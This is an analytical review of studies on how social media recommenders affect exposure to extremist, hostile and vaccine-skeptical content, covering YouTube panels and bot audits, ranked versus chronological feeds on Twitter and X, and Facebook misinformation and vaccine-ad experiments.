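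An estimate of harm that uses the share of visits needs a risk per view, while one that uses the share of people needs a risk per person who has had at least one such event.

The events also vary, as three examples in the 2022 version show. One person watched a video about the peoples of Middle-earth and followed a recommendation to a video on the ancient history of Ireland from an extremist channel. Another searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza, watched a video, and went on to one from PragerU, which was on the extremist list. A third moved from a video titled "Stop The Steal.us" to one alleging fraud in the 2020 presidential election. All three meet the definition, but they are unlikely to carry the same risk.

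The definition also leaves out some possible effects of the recommender. It excludes a person who subscribed to an extremist channel years ago because of a recommendation, and a subscriber who watches twice as much because of recommendations. It covers recommendations beside a video but not those on YouTube's homepage. The study may also have counted some people it should have excluded. The researchers could see a subscription only when someone watched a video from that channel, so some apparent non-subscribers may have subscribed to similar channels.

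### Why an earlier report found more exposure

*Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, an earlier report by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues for the Anti-Defamation League, gave figures about one and a half times as high. It found that 22.1 percent of participants had watched an alternative channel and 9.2 percent an extremist one.

Differences in channel lists, weighting, observation time or panel makeup are unlikely to explain the gaps. The report and the 2023 article used the same lists of 322 and 290 channels, and both used YouGov's weights. The report's average observation period was 131 days, almost the same as the article's. It had 915 participants instead of 1,181, but the representative, resentful and heavy-use groups made up similar proportions of both panels. Chance alone is also unlikely to produce such large gaps in panels of this size.

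The studies used different records of viewing. The report used the history that browsers keep automatically, which was available for 859 people, while the article used the extension's own log of the active tab. A browser's history can include a page that someone opened in a background tab and never looked at, and one such page is enough to count that person as a viewer.

The data also covered different months. The report's browsing history ran from 22 April to 21 October 2020, so it included the spring, when people may have watched more of these channels. YouTube removed some extremist channels that June, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the researchers usually could not identify the channel behind a deleted video.

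The report's analysis of recommendations used the extension's log, which began in July. Its results there were close to the article's: extremist channels received 0.4 percent of visits, compared with 0.51 percent in the article. The gap in the share of people exposed therefore probably comes from the browser histories, the spring months or both. The 2022 version found strong correlations between the two kinds of record, but that doesn't rule out the histories as a cause, because two records can agree on who watches most even if one counts more people as viewers.

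The report's figure for concentration is also puzzling. It states that 6.3 percent of participants accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels, which is ten times the share of participants given in the 2023 article. Only 9.2 percent watched any extremist video, so about two thirds of viewers would have done 80 percent of the viewing, which is hardly concentrated. The 6.3 percent may be a share of viewers instead, which would equal about 0.6 percent of all participants, in line with the article.

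### A larger panel from 2016 to 2019

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger panel run by the audience research company Nielsen. It covered 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019, and recorded 21.4 million video views. The data included the addresses of the pages people visited but not the recommendations they ignored.

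The researchers grouped people each month by the kind of political channel they watched most. The far-right group made up 0.05 percent of users and did not grow over the four years, but far-right channels' share of all watch time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. The researchers estimated that an average of 335,209 Americans watched at least one far-right video each month.

That is about one American in a thousand, far below the 6.1 percent in Chen and colleagues' panel. The two figures are hard to compare because one covers a month and the other about five, and the studies used different lists of channels. Also, only about 20 percent of Nielsen's desktop panel visited YouTube in a given month, while 91 percent of Chen and colleagues' participants visited it during their study.

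Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked for signs that recommendations were responsible for far-right viewing. If they were, people should usually arrive from another YouTube video, but 36 percent of far-right views came immediately after another video and 41 percent after a page outside YouTube. Far-right videos should also become more common late in a long session, but they were no more common towards the end of a session, or in longer sessions. Chen and colleagues likewise found no upward trend within sessions in 2020, and about half of the visits to extremist videos in their panel came from outside YouTube.

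The 36 percent is only a rough guide to the recommender's influence. Another 8 percent of far-right views came from YouTube's homepage, which also recommends videos. Some views that appeared to come from other websites may have followed a video playing in a background tab. But a person who clicks on a recommended video might have looked for it anyway.

People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues think this fits people already having this preference better than the recommender creating it, but they acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out an effect of recommendations.

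They also tested whether a burst of viewing predicted more viewing later. After people first watched at least four far-right videos in one session, their daily viewing of such videos rose by about 31 seconds more than it did for similar people who had never watched more than one per session. The researchers warn against concluding that the burst caused the increase, since people may watch four videos in a row because their interest is already growing.

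### The case that harmful exposure is low and concentrated

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) draw on these studies and many others in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They argue that most people see little false or extremist content, that a small minority who seek it out see most of it, and that public debate exaggerates the role of algorithms. Three of the five authors had worked on one of the two YouTube panels, so the review relies partly on their own research.

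Exposure is similarly concentrated on other platforms and topics. Around the 2016 US presidential election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. Between 2016 and 2019, less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of vaccine-skeptical content. Budak and colleagues also repeat the doubtful figure of 6.3 percent for extremist YouTube channels, although the 2023 article's figure of 0.6 percent would have supported their point more strongly.

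Much of Budak and colleagues' argument concerns denominators. Journalists widely cited Facebook's report that posts by Russian trolls may have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues consider the small share a better guide to the likely effect, because persuasion often takes repetition and changes in attitude tend to fade. One of them, the economist David Rothschild, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

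The panels are good evidence against any estimate based on the average user watching a lot of extremist video. They are weaker evidence about the total harm. If the few heavy viewers are also the most susceptible, most of the harm could fall on a group that barely affects the average. But if they already held extreme views, hundreds of hours of video might change little. Budak and colleagues think the risk is greatest among heavy consumers and want platforms to measure exposure among them.

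They also acknowledge that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. They expect false and extremist content to be more common elsewhere, partly because platforms moderate it less there. In 2020, only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States.

### Why the panels may miss some of the harm

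Chen and colleagues describe their count of rabbit hole events as a lower bound, mainly because they could not record viewing on phones and had trouble recruiting heavy viewers of fringe channels. The missing phone data could matter a great deal. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that 40 percent of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube each month, twice the share in their desktop panel, but they could not see what the mobile panelists watched.

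Chen and colleagues also collected their data after YouTube had changed its recommendations. In January 2019, the company announced that it would reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules. By December, it reported that more than 30 changes had led to an average 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching these videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against records of what people watched.

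If the 70 percent figure is right, this viewing was about 3.3 times as high before the changes. If rabbit hole events fell in the same proportion, they previously made up about 0.03 percent of visits instead of 0.01 percent. That is still a small share, but three times as many events could mean roughly three times as much harm from this source. The Nielsen panel, which mostly predates the changes, also shows no drift towards far-right videos within sessions. This is some evidence against a very large earlier effect.

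A harder problem is that the recommender may already have drawn in the most susceptible people before the 2020 panel. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017, subscribed, and grew more resentful would appear in the panel as a resentful subscriber who seeks out such videos. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their attitude measures date from late 2018, too late to rule it out.

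The Nielsen panel began earlier and followed people's viewing from month to month. On average, 4 percent of the right-wing group moved to the far-right group the following month, compared with 1 percent of the centrist group and almost nobody from the left. The far-right group did not grow because people also left it. A group of constant size can still gain many new people over several years. The data do not show how many joined because of a recommendation, or whether their beliefs changed.

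The panel's small percentages represent many people because the United States has more than 250 million adults. If the 1.0 percent applied to 250 million people, 2.5 million of them would have followed a recommendation to an extremist channel in the way the definition requires, with a confidence interval of 750,000 to 4.5 million. This estimate counts people exposed, most of whom may have come to no harm. A panel of 1,181 people is also far too small to show whether one in 100,000 of those exposed turns to violence.

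### A panel that also measured changes in views

More recent work has linked viewing to changes in people's opinions. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 members of a YouGov panel in August 2021 and again in August 2022. For two of five issues, such as abortion and immigration, each person said whether they would support a group that fought for their beliefs even if it broke the law or used violence.

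The researchers took each person's larger increase across the two issues and classified 158 people, or 14.4 percent, as "more extreme" because that increase was more than one standard deviation above the average. The cutoff depends on how the scores are spread. About 16 percent of people would exceed it in any bell-shaped distribution, even if the changes were only random variation in how people answered, so the result does not mean that 14.4 percent of the panel became radicalized.

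Chandio and Nithyanand excluded people with fewer than 50 recorded videos, then compared 52 people from the more extreme group with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The more extreme group watched videos with 6.8 percent more language expressing anger and 13 percent more expressing grievance. They watched fewer videos, an average of 1,447 compared with 1,894, so the amount of viewing does not explain the difference.

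The evidence that these videos have an effect is weak. The statistical test compared thousands of videos from the same 52 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Over the year, anger in the more extreme group's videos also fell by more than a quarter, while it rose by about a tenth in the other group's. People who were already becoming angrier could also have chosen angrier videos.

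The study suggests that lists of extremist channels may leave out relevant viewing. Among the 34 channels that the more extreme group watched unusually heavily, 70 percent were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC. The researchers had no record of what YouTube recommended to these people, so they could not tell how much of this viewing came from recommendations or what people would have watched without them.

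## How much exposure the recommender adds

The chain requires the number of extra exposures the recommender causes, which neither panels nor audits can measure. Chen and colleagues recorded both the recommendations and the clicks, but they could not observe what the same people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

Audits don't compare recommended videos with what real users would choose on their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, illustrate this with two hypothetical users with the same tastes. One clicks only on recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos. The other ignores every recommendation and watches equally partisan videos. The recommender hasn't added any partisan exposure, but an audit that simulated only the first user would wrongly suggest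 that it had.

### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that copy a real person's viewing and then switch to following recommendations. The viewing histories came from members of Nielsen's US desktop panel between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took stretches of 120 consecutive videos from people who had watched at least 140, then chose 125 of these histories, 32 almost entirely centrist and 93 with far-right viewing. They deliberately oversampled far-right histories because these made up only 1.12 percent of the full sample and came from 90 people.

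For each history, the experiment had four steps:

1. Four accounts watch the first 60 videos in the history, so YouTube receives the same information about each.
2. One account, the control, goes on to the next 60 videos the real person watched.
3. The other three accounts watch 60 videos chosen by fixed rules. One always takes the top suggestion beside the video, one picks at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
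4. The researchers score the politics of every video and subtract each rule-following account's score from the control's.

Scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos within 0.08 of zero count as centrist, and those above 0.16 count as far right. If the control scores higher, the real person watched more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The researchers attribute the difference to the person's preferences.

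For centrist histories, all four accounts watched mostly nonpartisan videos. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reported a conventionally small effect size, below 0.2, for these viewers. For far-right histories, all three rule-following accounts moved towards the center, and moved further when the real person had watched more far-right videos.

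For someone whose history has no centrist, right or far-right videos, the researchers' statistical model predicts a gap of 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for random suggestions beside the video and 0.047 for the homepage. For the top suggestion, each far-right video among the first 60 adds about 0.003 and each centrist one subtracts about 0.001. The predicted gap for someone who watched 40 far-right and 20 centrist videos is therefore about 0.13. That is enough to lower the average score of a person's viewing from 0.20, well into the far-right range, to 0.07, which counts as centrist.

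The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos. The team found similar results for far-left viewers, and for the heaviest far-right viewers when the accounts also subscribed to those viewers' three favorite channels.

The bots also help explain an earlier finding from the Nielsen panel, that people watched more far-right videos after a burst of them. After such bursts, real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that relied on recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst is a sign of growing interest and that the recommender does not overreact to it.

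None of these gaps can be used directly in the chain, which needs a number of videos. A lower average score could mean that there were fewer far-right videos, or that there were just as many but the other videos leaned further left.

### When a viewer switches to moderate videos

Another experiment tested how long far-right viewing affects recommendations after a person's interests change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used 44 viewing histories with medium or high levels of far-right content. Some accounts copied 30 videos from one of these histories and others copied 120. All the accounts then switched to copying the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer.

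The suggestions beside the video adapted quickly. After about 30 videos from the centrist history, they were indistinguishable from those a centrist viewer receives, and far-right suggestions disappeared after 30 to 40. The length of the far-right history did not affect how quickly they adapted. The homepage adapted more slowly. Its average score became moderate after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right suggestions remained after 90, and the average stayed higher for accounts with the longer far-right history.

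Participants in Chen and colleagues' panel averaged about seven video visits a day. At that rate, 30 videos would take four or five days. The experiment covers only viewers who stop watching far-right videos completely, so it does not show what YouTube recommends to someone who has mostly lost interest but still clicks on one now and then.

### Whether the recommender moderates viewing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". That conclusion depends on the baseline, a control account that copies the viewing of a real person, which already includes videos reached through recommendations. The experiment therefore compares relying entirely on recommendations with an ordinary mix of recommendations, searches, subscriptions and outside links.

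A recommender can suggest a smaller share of far-right videos than a person finds by searching and still add to the total they see. Suppose someone watches 60 videos, 30 found by searching and 30 through recommendations. Ten of the searched videos and three of the recommended ones are far right. An account that watched 60 recommended videos would see about six far-right videos instead of 13, so the recommender would appear to moderate this person's viewing. Yet without recommendations, the person would see three fewer far-right videos, unless they filled the time with more searching.

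The estimate also depends on the rule for choosing videos. The starting gap is three times as large when accounts pick random homepage videos as when they pick random suggestions beside the video, and real people follow neither rule. If two of 30 suggestions are far right, an account picking at random will choose one about once in 15 tries, while a committed far-right viewer may choose one every time.

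Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of the rule in the simulation that Chandio and colleagues describe. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, the most extreme of which appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed. When a user with one far-right item in their history picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users picked according to taste, they chose extreme items less often than they would have when choosing from the whole catalog without a recommender.

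Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it happens on YouTube. To test whether it does, the bot experiment would have needed an account that chose among recommendations according to the real person's taste.

The bots may also have received less personalized recommendations than the people they copied. Each bot started with a cleared watch history and built a new one from 60 videos, watching each for half as long as the real person had, up to 10 minutes. If YouTube recommends more generic videos to accounts with less activity, part of the apparent moderation comes from the experiment. The test with subscriptions makes this less likely, but three subscriptions are not equivalent to years of activity.

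A more basic problem with both the bots and the panels is that earlier recommendations may have shaped the viewing histories. The recommender would then appear to moderate a taste it had helped to create. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) gives some support for this concern. In its simulations for Amazon and the music service Last.fm, the feedback between recommendations and choices steadily narrowed what each user consumed, with every recommender tested and however often users followed its suggestions. Narrower viewing isn't necessarily more extreme, but the narrowing does mean that a recorded history is partly a product of the recommender.

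The accounts ran in early 2023, four years after YouTube changed how it recommended borderline videos, and copied only desktop viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the years after that change because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier recommender. Their experiment is good evidence that YouTube's suggestions in 2023 were milder than what established far-right viewers were already watching, but much weaker evidence about how many far-right videos those people would have watched without any suggestions.

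### Ranked and chronological feeds for the same person

On platforms where people follow accounts, researchers can compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers requested the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

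Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side, by 0.24. People also said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17. An earlier version under the same title gives percentages for political tweets:

| Share of political tweets | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
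| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |
| From the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| From the opposing side | 16% | 11% |

Ranking therefore added about eight hostile tweets for every 100 political tweets. This is closer to a measure of added exposure than a difference in average scores is, but the total number of hostile tweets added also depends on how many political tweets each feed contains and how far people scroll.

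For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall but liked the ranked political tweets less. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

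By this measure, Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile content than either the chronological feed or their own choices would have, whereas YouTube's recommendations were milder than users' choices. Besides covering different platforms, the studies measured choice differently. The researchers studying YouTube counted what people watched, while those studying Twitter asked people what they wanted to see. Someone may click on an angry post and still say they would rather not have seen it. The third feed was also limited by its small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected.

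The recommender also influences the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them, and that writers may learn to produce the kind of tweets it ranks highly. If either effect increases the anger in the chronological feed, comparing the two feeds underestimates how much anger the ranking adds in the long run.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

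Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, tested whether the ranking on X (formerly Twitter) favors posts that match what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed an extension that collected both their ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model labeled the posts for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of appearing in the ranked feed. They then correlated the order of those effects with each user's own ranking of the values, where 1 would mean the orders matched exactly and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

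Posts from followed accounts broadly matched users' values, with an average correlation of 0.302, but the values that ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.150). This negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). The ranking gave the biggest boosts to values such as rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and it demoted caring. An experiment on X described by Nature Asia (2026) likewise found that the ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts.

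A negative correlation can occur even when most of a user's feed fits their values, because ranking might give only a small boost to the posts from followed accounts that fit those values least. The comparison also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A post that conflicts with someone's values may be harmless or even informative, so the correlation can't be used to count harmful exposures.

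Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that did not match theirs. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the software may show them more such posts. This is still a hypothesis because the engagement data came from only 149 people and the study did not change how anyone's feed weighted replies.

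The result may also be out of date. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, told users in August 2026 that X no longer favored replies in this way, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said a change the month before had given more weight to replies to friends' posts and cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

### How the baseline can reverse the answer

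Estimates of how much exposure a recommender adds depend on what its feed is compared with. In this invented example, ten of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed are hostile. The table compares that feed with three alternatives.

| Alternative to the ranked feed | Hostile posts per 100 | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Latest posts from followed accounts | 6 | +4 |
| Posts the user would seek out alone | 14 | −4 |
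| Random posts from the whole platform | 3 | +7 |

Suppose that a million such users each see 100 posts a day, and that one hostile post in 100,000 harms the person who sees it. The recommender then harms about 14,600 more people a year than a chronological feed would and about 25,600 more than a random feed would, but about 14,600 fewer than the users' own choices would. All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A regulator considering a rule that platforms must offer a chronological feed needs the first, while someone who plans to turn off recommendations and search for videos instead needs the comparison with their own choices.

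The recommender can also increase exposure for some users and reduce it for others. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. It ran from 20 February to 24 March 2023, according to the trial's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023). Two million users received random posts instead of their personalized feed, and 6 million kept the usual recommender. Kalra counted "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive, to identify attacks on India's Muslim minority.

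On average, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27 percent. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those with the recommender saw 38 a month and those with the random feed saw 49 percent fewer. Among users who had previously seen very few, those with the recommender saw 10 a month and those with the random feed saw about 13. The recommender therefore increased exposure for people who already saw many toxic posts and reduced it for people who saw few. If the risk of harm per view differs between these groups, the 27 percent average could be a poor guide to the change in harm.

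People also used the platform less when the posts were random. In the abstract of a March 2025 version, Kalra attributes the overall fall in toxic posts viewed mainly to this, particularly among users with more interest in such posts. But the heaviest viewers of toxic content viewed 23 percent fewer posts in total, which alone would have reduced the toxic posts they saw from 38 to about 29. They saw about 19, so roughly half of the fall came from the different mix of posts.

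A recommender changes how much people view as well as what they view, so it can lower the share of harmful posts while raising their number. For example, 1.9 percent of 130 posts is more than 2 percent of 100. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found that users with ranked timelines saw a slightly lower rate of marginally abusive posts, but more of them in total because they viewed more posts. The chain requires the number of harmful posts viewed rather than their share.

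In Kalra's follow-up survey, the users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms after losing their personalized feed. If they found similar posts there, data from the original platform alone would overstate the drop in their total exposure.

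## Multiplying effect per view by number of views

To estimate how many people were harmed from the number of harmful posts viewed, a researcher needs to know the effect of one view. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, May 2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much each headline about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, then multiplied that by the number of Facebook users who saw it. They concluded that about 3 million more Americans might have gotten vaccinated if they had not seen these headlines in early 2021.

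### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

The researchers first measured persuasion in two survey experiments with 18,725 Americans in total, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In the first, 8,603 people answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The effect varied substantially between pieces, but not significantly with people's age, gender, party, vaccination status or earlier intentions.

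The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles about the vaccine. A separate group rated each headline for how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favored, and whether it suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how harmful the headline made the vaccine seem. The type of website the headline came from, mainstream or low-quality, also made no significant difference.

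This allowed the researchers to estimate the effects of headlines they had not tested. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine. The links dated from January to March 2021, and Facebook users had publicly shared each one more than 100 times. Facebook's data showed how many users viewed each link. One exposure in this study is therefore one person seeing one link, and most of these people probably read only the headline.

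The experiments covered 130 headlines, about 1 percent of the number of links, so nearly all of the total comes from predictions. A small error in the predictions can become large when multiplied by the number of views. If the model overestimated the average effect by 0.1 percentage points, the total for 500 million views would include 500,000 people who had not changed their minds.

### Rebuilding the arithmetic

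Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, as CIDRAP's *Study* reports. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States. Using the average effect from the first experiment, the calculation is:

8.7 million views × 0.015 = about 130,000 people

130,000 people / 233 million users = about 0.056 percent

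Allen and colleagues' own estimate is 0.05 percentage points per user. It differs slightly because they predicted a separate effect for each link instead of applying the 1.5-point average to every link.

Links that fact-checkers had not flagged but that suggested the vaccine was harmful lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user. That is about 46 times as much as the flagged links, and equivalent to 5.3 million people. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

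| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged skeptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Fall in intentions per Facebook user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |
| Equivalent number of people | 117,000 | 5.3 million |
| Fall in intentions per view | About 1.3 points | More than 0.5 points |

The bottom-right figure is a minimum because it assumes a billion views, and the effect per view would be larger if there were fewer. Rand told MIT Sloan that the unflagged content did less harm per exposure than the flagged content, which would put the unflagged content's effect between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The number of views therefore accounts for most of the 46-fold difference.

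One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. If it lowered vaccination intentions by only 0.2 points among the people who saw it, it did as much damage as all the flagged misinformation. The article reported that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible.

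The 5.3 million figure comes from an average change in intentions, so it is not a count of people who decided against the vaccine. Some people who became less willing may still have gotten vaccinated, and others had never planned to.

### Ads tested on Facebook and Instagram

People in a survey experiment pay attention to a headline because someone has asked them to look at it. On Facebook, the same headline appears among everything else in the feed, and many people who count as viewers may barely notice it. Experiments on the platform itself avoid this problem.

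The largest set of such experiments tested ads that encouraged vaccination. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 experiments on Facebook and Instagram from December 2020 to November 2021. The ads came from 174 public health organizations, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiments, and three of the four researchers had financial ties to the company. However, the data include nearly all such experiments from that period, so the results do not depend on which ones someone chose to publish.

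Meta randomly assigned users to a treatment or control group for each campaign. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022), whenever the campaign's ad won the automatic auction for a place in someone's feed, Meta sent it to people in the treatment group and withheld it from people in the control group. Meta then polled some people from both groups 4 to 48 hours later.

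The typical experiment had 1,861 responses, enough to reliably detect only effects of about six percentage points or more. Of the 819 experiments, 99 found a significant effect by a lenient standard that about 82 would have met by chance if the ads had no effect. By pooling all 1.5 million responses, the researchers found that the ads raised the share of positive answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7 percent. They multiplied 0.55 percent by 2.1 billion people to estimate that the campaigns influenced about 11.6 million. Other ways of analyzing the data gave effects between 0.44 and 0.64 points, or about 9 to 13 million people.

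Athey and colleagues counted each answer as either positive or not, so their estimate is closer to a count of people than an average change on a scale would be. But the 0.55-point estimate combines seven different questions. The ads raised the share of people who knew where to get vaccinated by 1.23 percentage points and the share who thought the vaccine was safe by 0.62. The share willing to get vaccinated, the outcome closest to Allen and colleagues', rose by only 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.42, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.9. If 0.10 is right and applies to everyone the campaigns reached, the campaigns made 2.1 million more people willing to get vaccinated, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

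### What changes when people see a post in a feed

The effect on willingness in these experiments was probably smaller than the 1.5 points in Allen and colleagues' first experiment, but the two studies tested very different messages. An ad from a health agency may be less persuasive than a frightening newspaper headline. In the campaigns that included a question about whether the advertiser was a trustworthy source of information on the vaccine, only 36.5 percent of people answered positively. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from seeing a message in a feed instead of a survey.

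Delivery in a feed does change several things, including attention. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* used the same type of Meta experiment to examine five campaigns. In the most memorable one, ad recall was 11.6 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, so most people who received the ad probably did not remember it. Effects on attitudes were smaller. Belief in the importance of vaccination rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three campaigns, and concern about side effects did not change significantly.

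Athey and colleagues' estimate already allows for some inattention, because Meta did not poll people in the treatment group who scrolled past the ad or never reached it. The 0.55 points is therefore an effect on people who saw it. Meta did poll people in the control group who would have scrolled past, so the two groups differ slightly. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and how likely people were to respond, and found the groups similar in other ways they could measure.

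Allen and colleagues' experiments measured the headline's effect in the same survey that showed it, when the effect was probably near its strongest. Meta's polls came hours or days later and had no visible connection to the ad, so some of the effect could have faded and people had less reason to give the answer they thought the advertiser wanted. But even two days is short compared with the weeks or months in which people decided whether to get vaccinated.

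The studies also counted repeated exposure differently. Athey and colleagues treated all 376 campaigns as one, so someone who saw ads from three of them counted once. The average campaign reached 12.9 million people, so their combined reach was about 4.9 billion, counting people once for each campaign that reached them. Applying the 0.55 percent effect to that total would give 27 million people influenced instead of 11.6 million. Allen and colleagues added up the effects of every skeptical link a person saw. The average user saw about 12 vaccine links of any kind in three months. If a second or third skeptical headline has less effect than the first, adding the effects gives too high a total.

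### From intentions to vaccinations

In the final step of their estimate, Allen and colleagues convert 5.3 million changed intentions to about 3 million fewer people vaccinated, a ratio of a little under 0.6. Allen called the result a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), and MIT Sloan calls it exploratory.

A conversion rate from Athey and colleagues gives almost the same answer. They compared survey responses with vaccination records in 2,710 American counties and found that each additional positive response was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations. Multiplying 5.3 million by 0.6 gives 3.2 million. They used the same rate to convert their cost of $3.41 per person influenced into $5.68 per additional vaccination.

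However, the rate comes from comparing counties, not from tracking people whose minds were changed. A county where more people favor vaccination may also have older residents or more clinics, and its residents may have held their views for months. Someone whose answer changes after seeing a single ad may be much less likely to get vaccinated. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion would fail if the ads' effect faded quickly, or if people who were close to getting vaccinated faced practical barriers that the county averages do not reflect.

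Trials that used actual vaccination records found much smaller effects. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2023) tested UNICEF ads that reached more than 110 million people in Ukraine, India and Pakistan. The researchers had chosen these ads because the ads had improved attitudes in earlier experiments on Facebook. In Ukraine, they randomly assigned regions to receive the ads for either five or ten weeks and found no effect on first doses, with a margin of error of about 8 percent. In India, they assigned 40 of 174 districts to receive the ads and also found no increase. The study in Pakistan had no control group, and its results were too imprecise to be useful.

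Winters and colleagues suggest that the ads may have changed attitudes without changing behavior. But in a survey of Facebook users in Ukraine, they found no effect on trust in vaccines or on unvaccinated people's intentions to get vaccinated. The ads may have stopped persuading people by then. The campaigns ran between late 2021 and early 2022, months after the initial tests, when many of the people who were easiest to persuade had already gotten vaccinated. The trial therefore shows that ads that change attitudes in an early test can fail to increase vaccinations later. It doesn't show whether the later ads failed to change attitudes or changed them without leading to more vaccinations.

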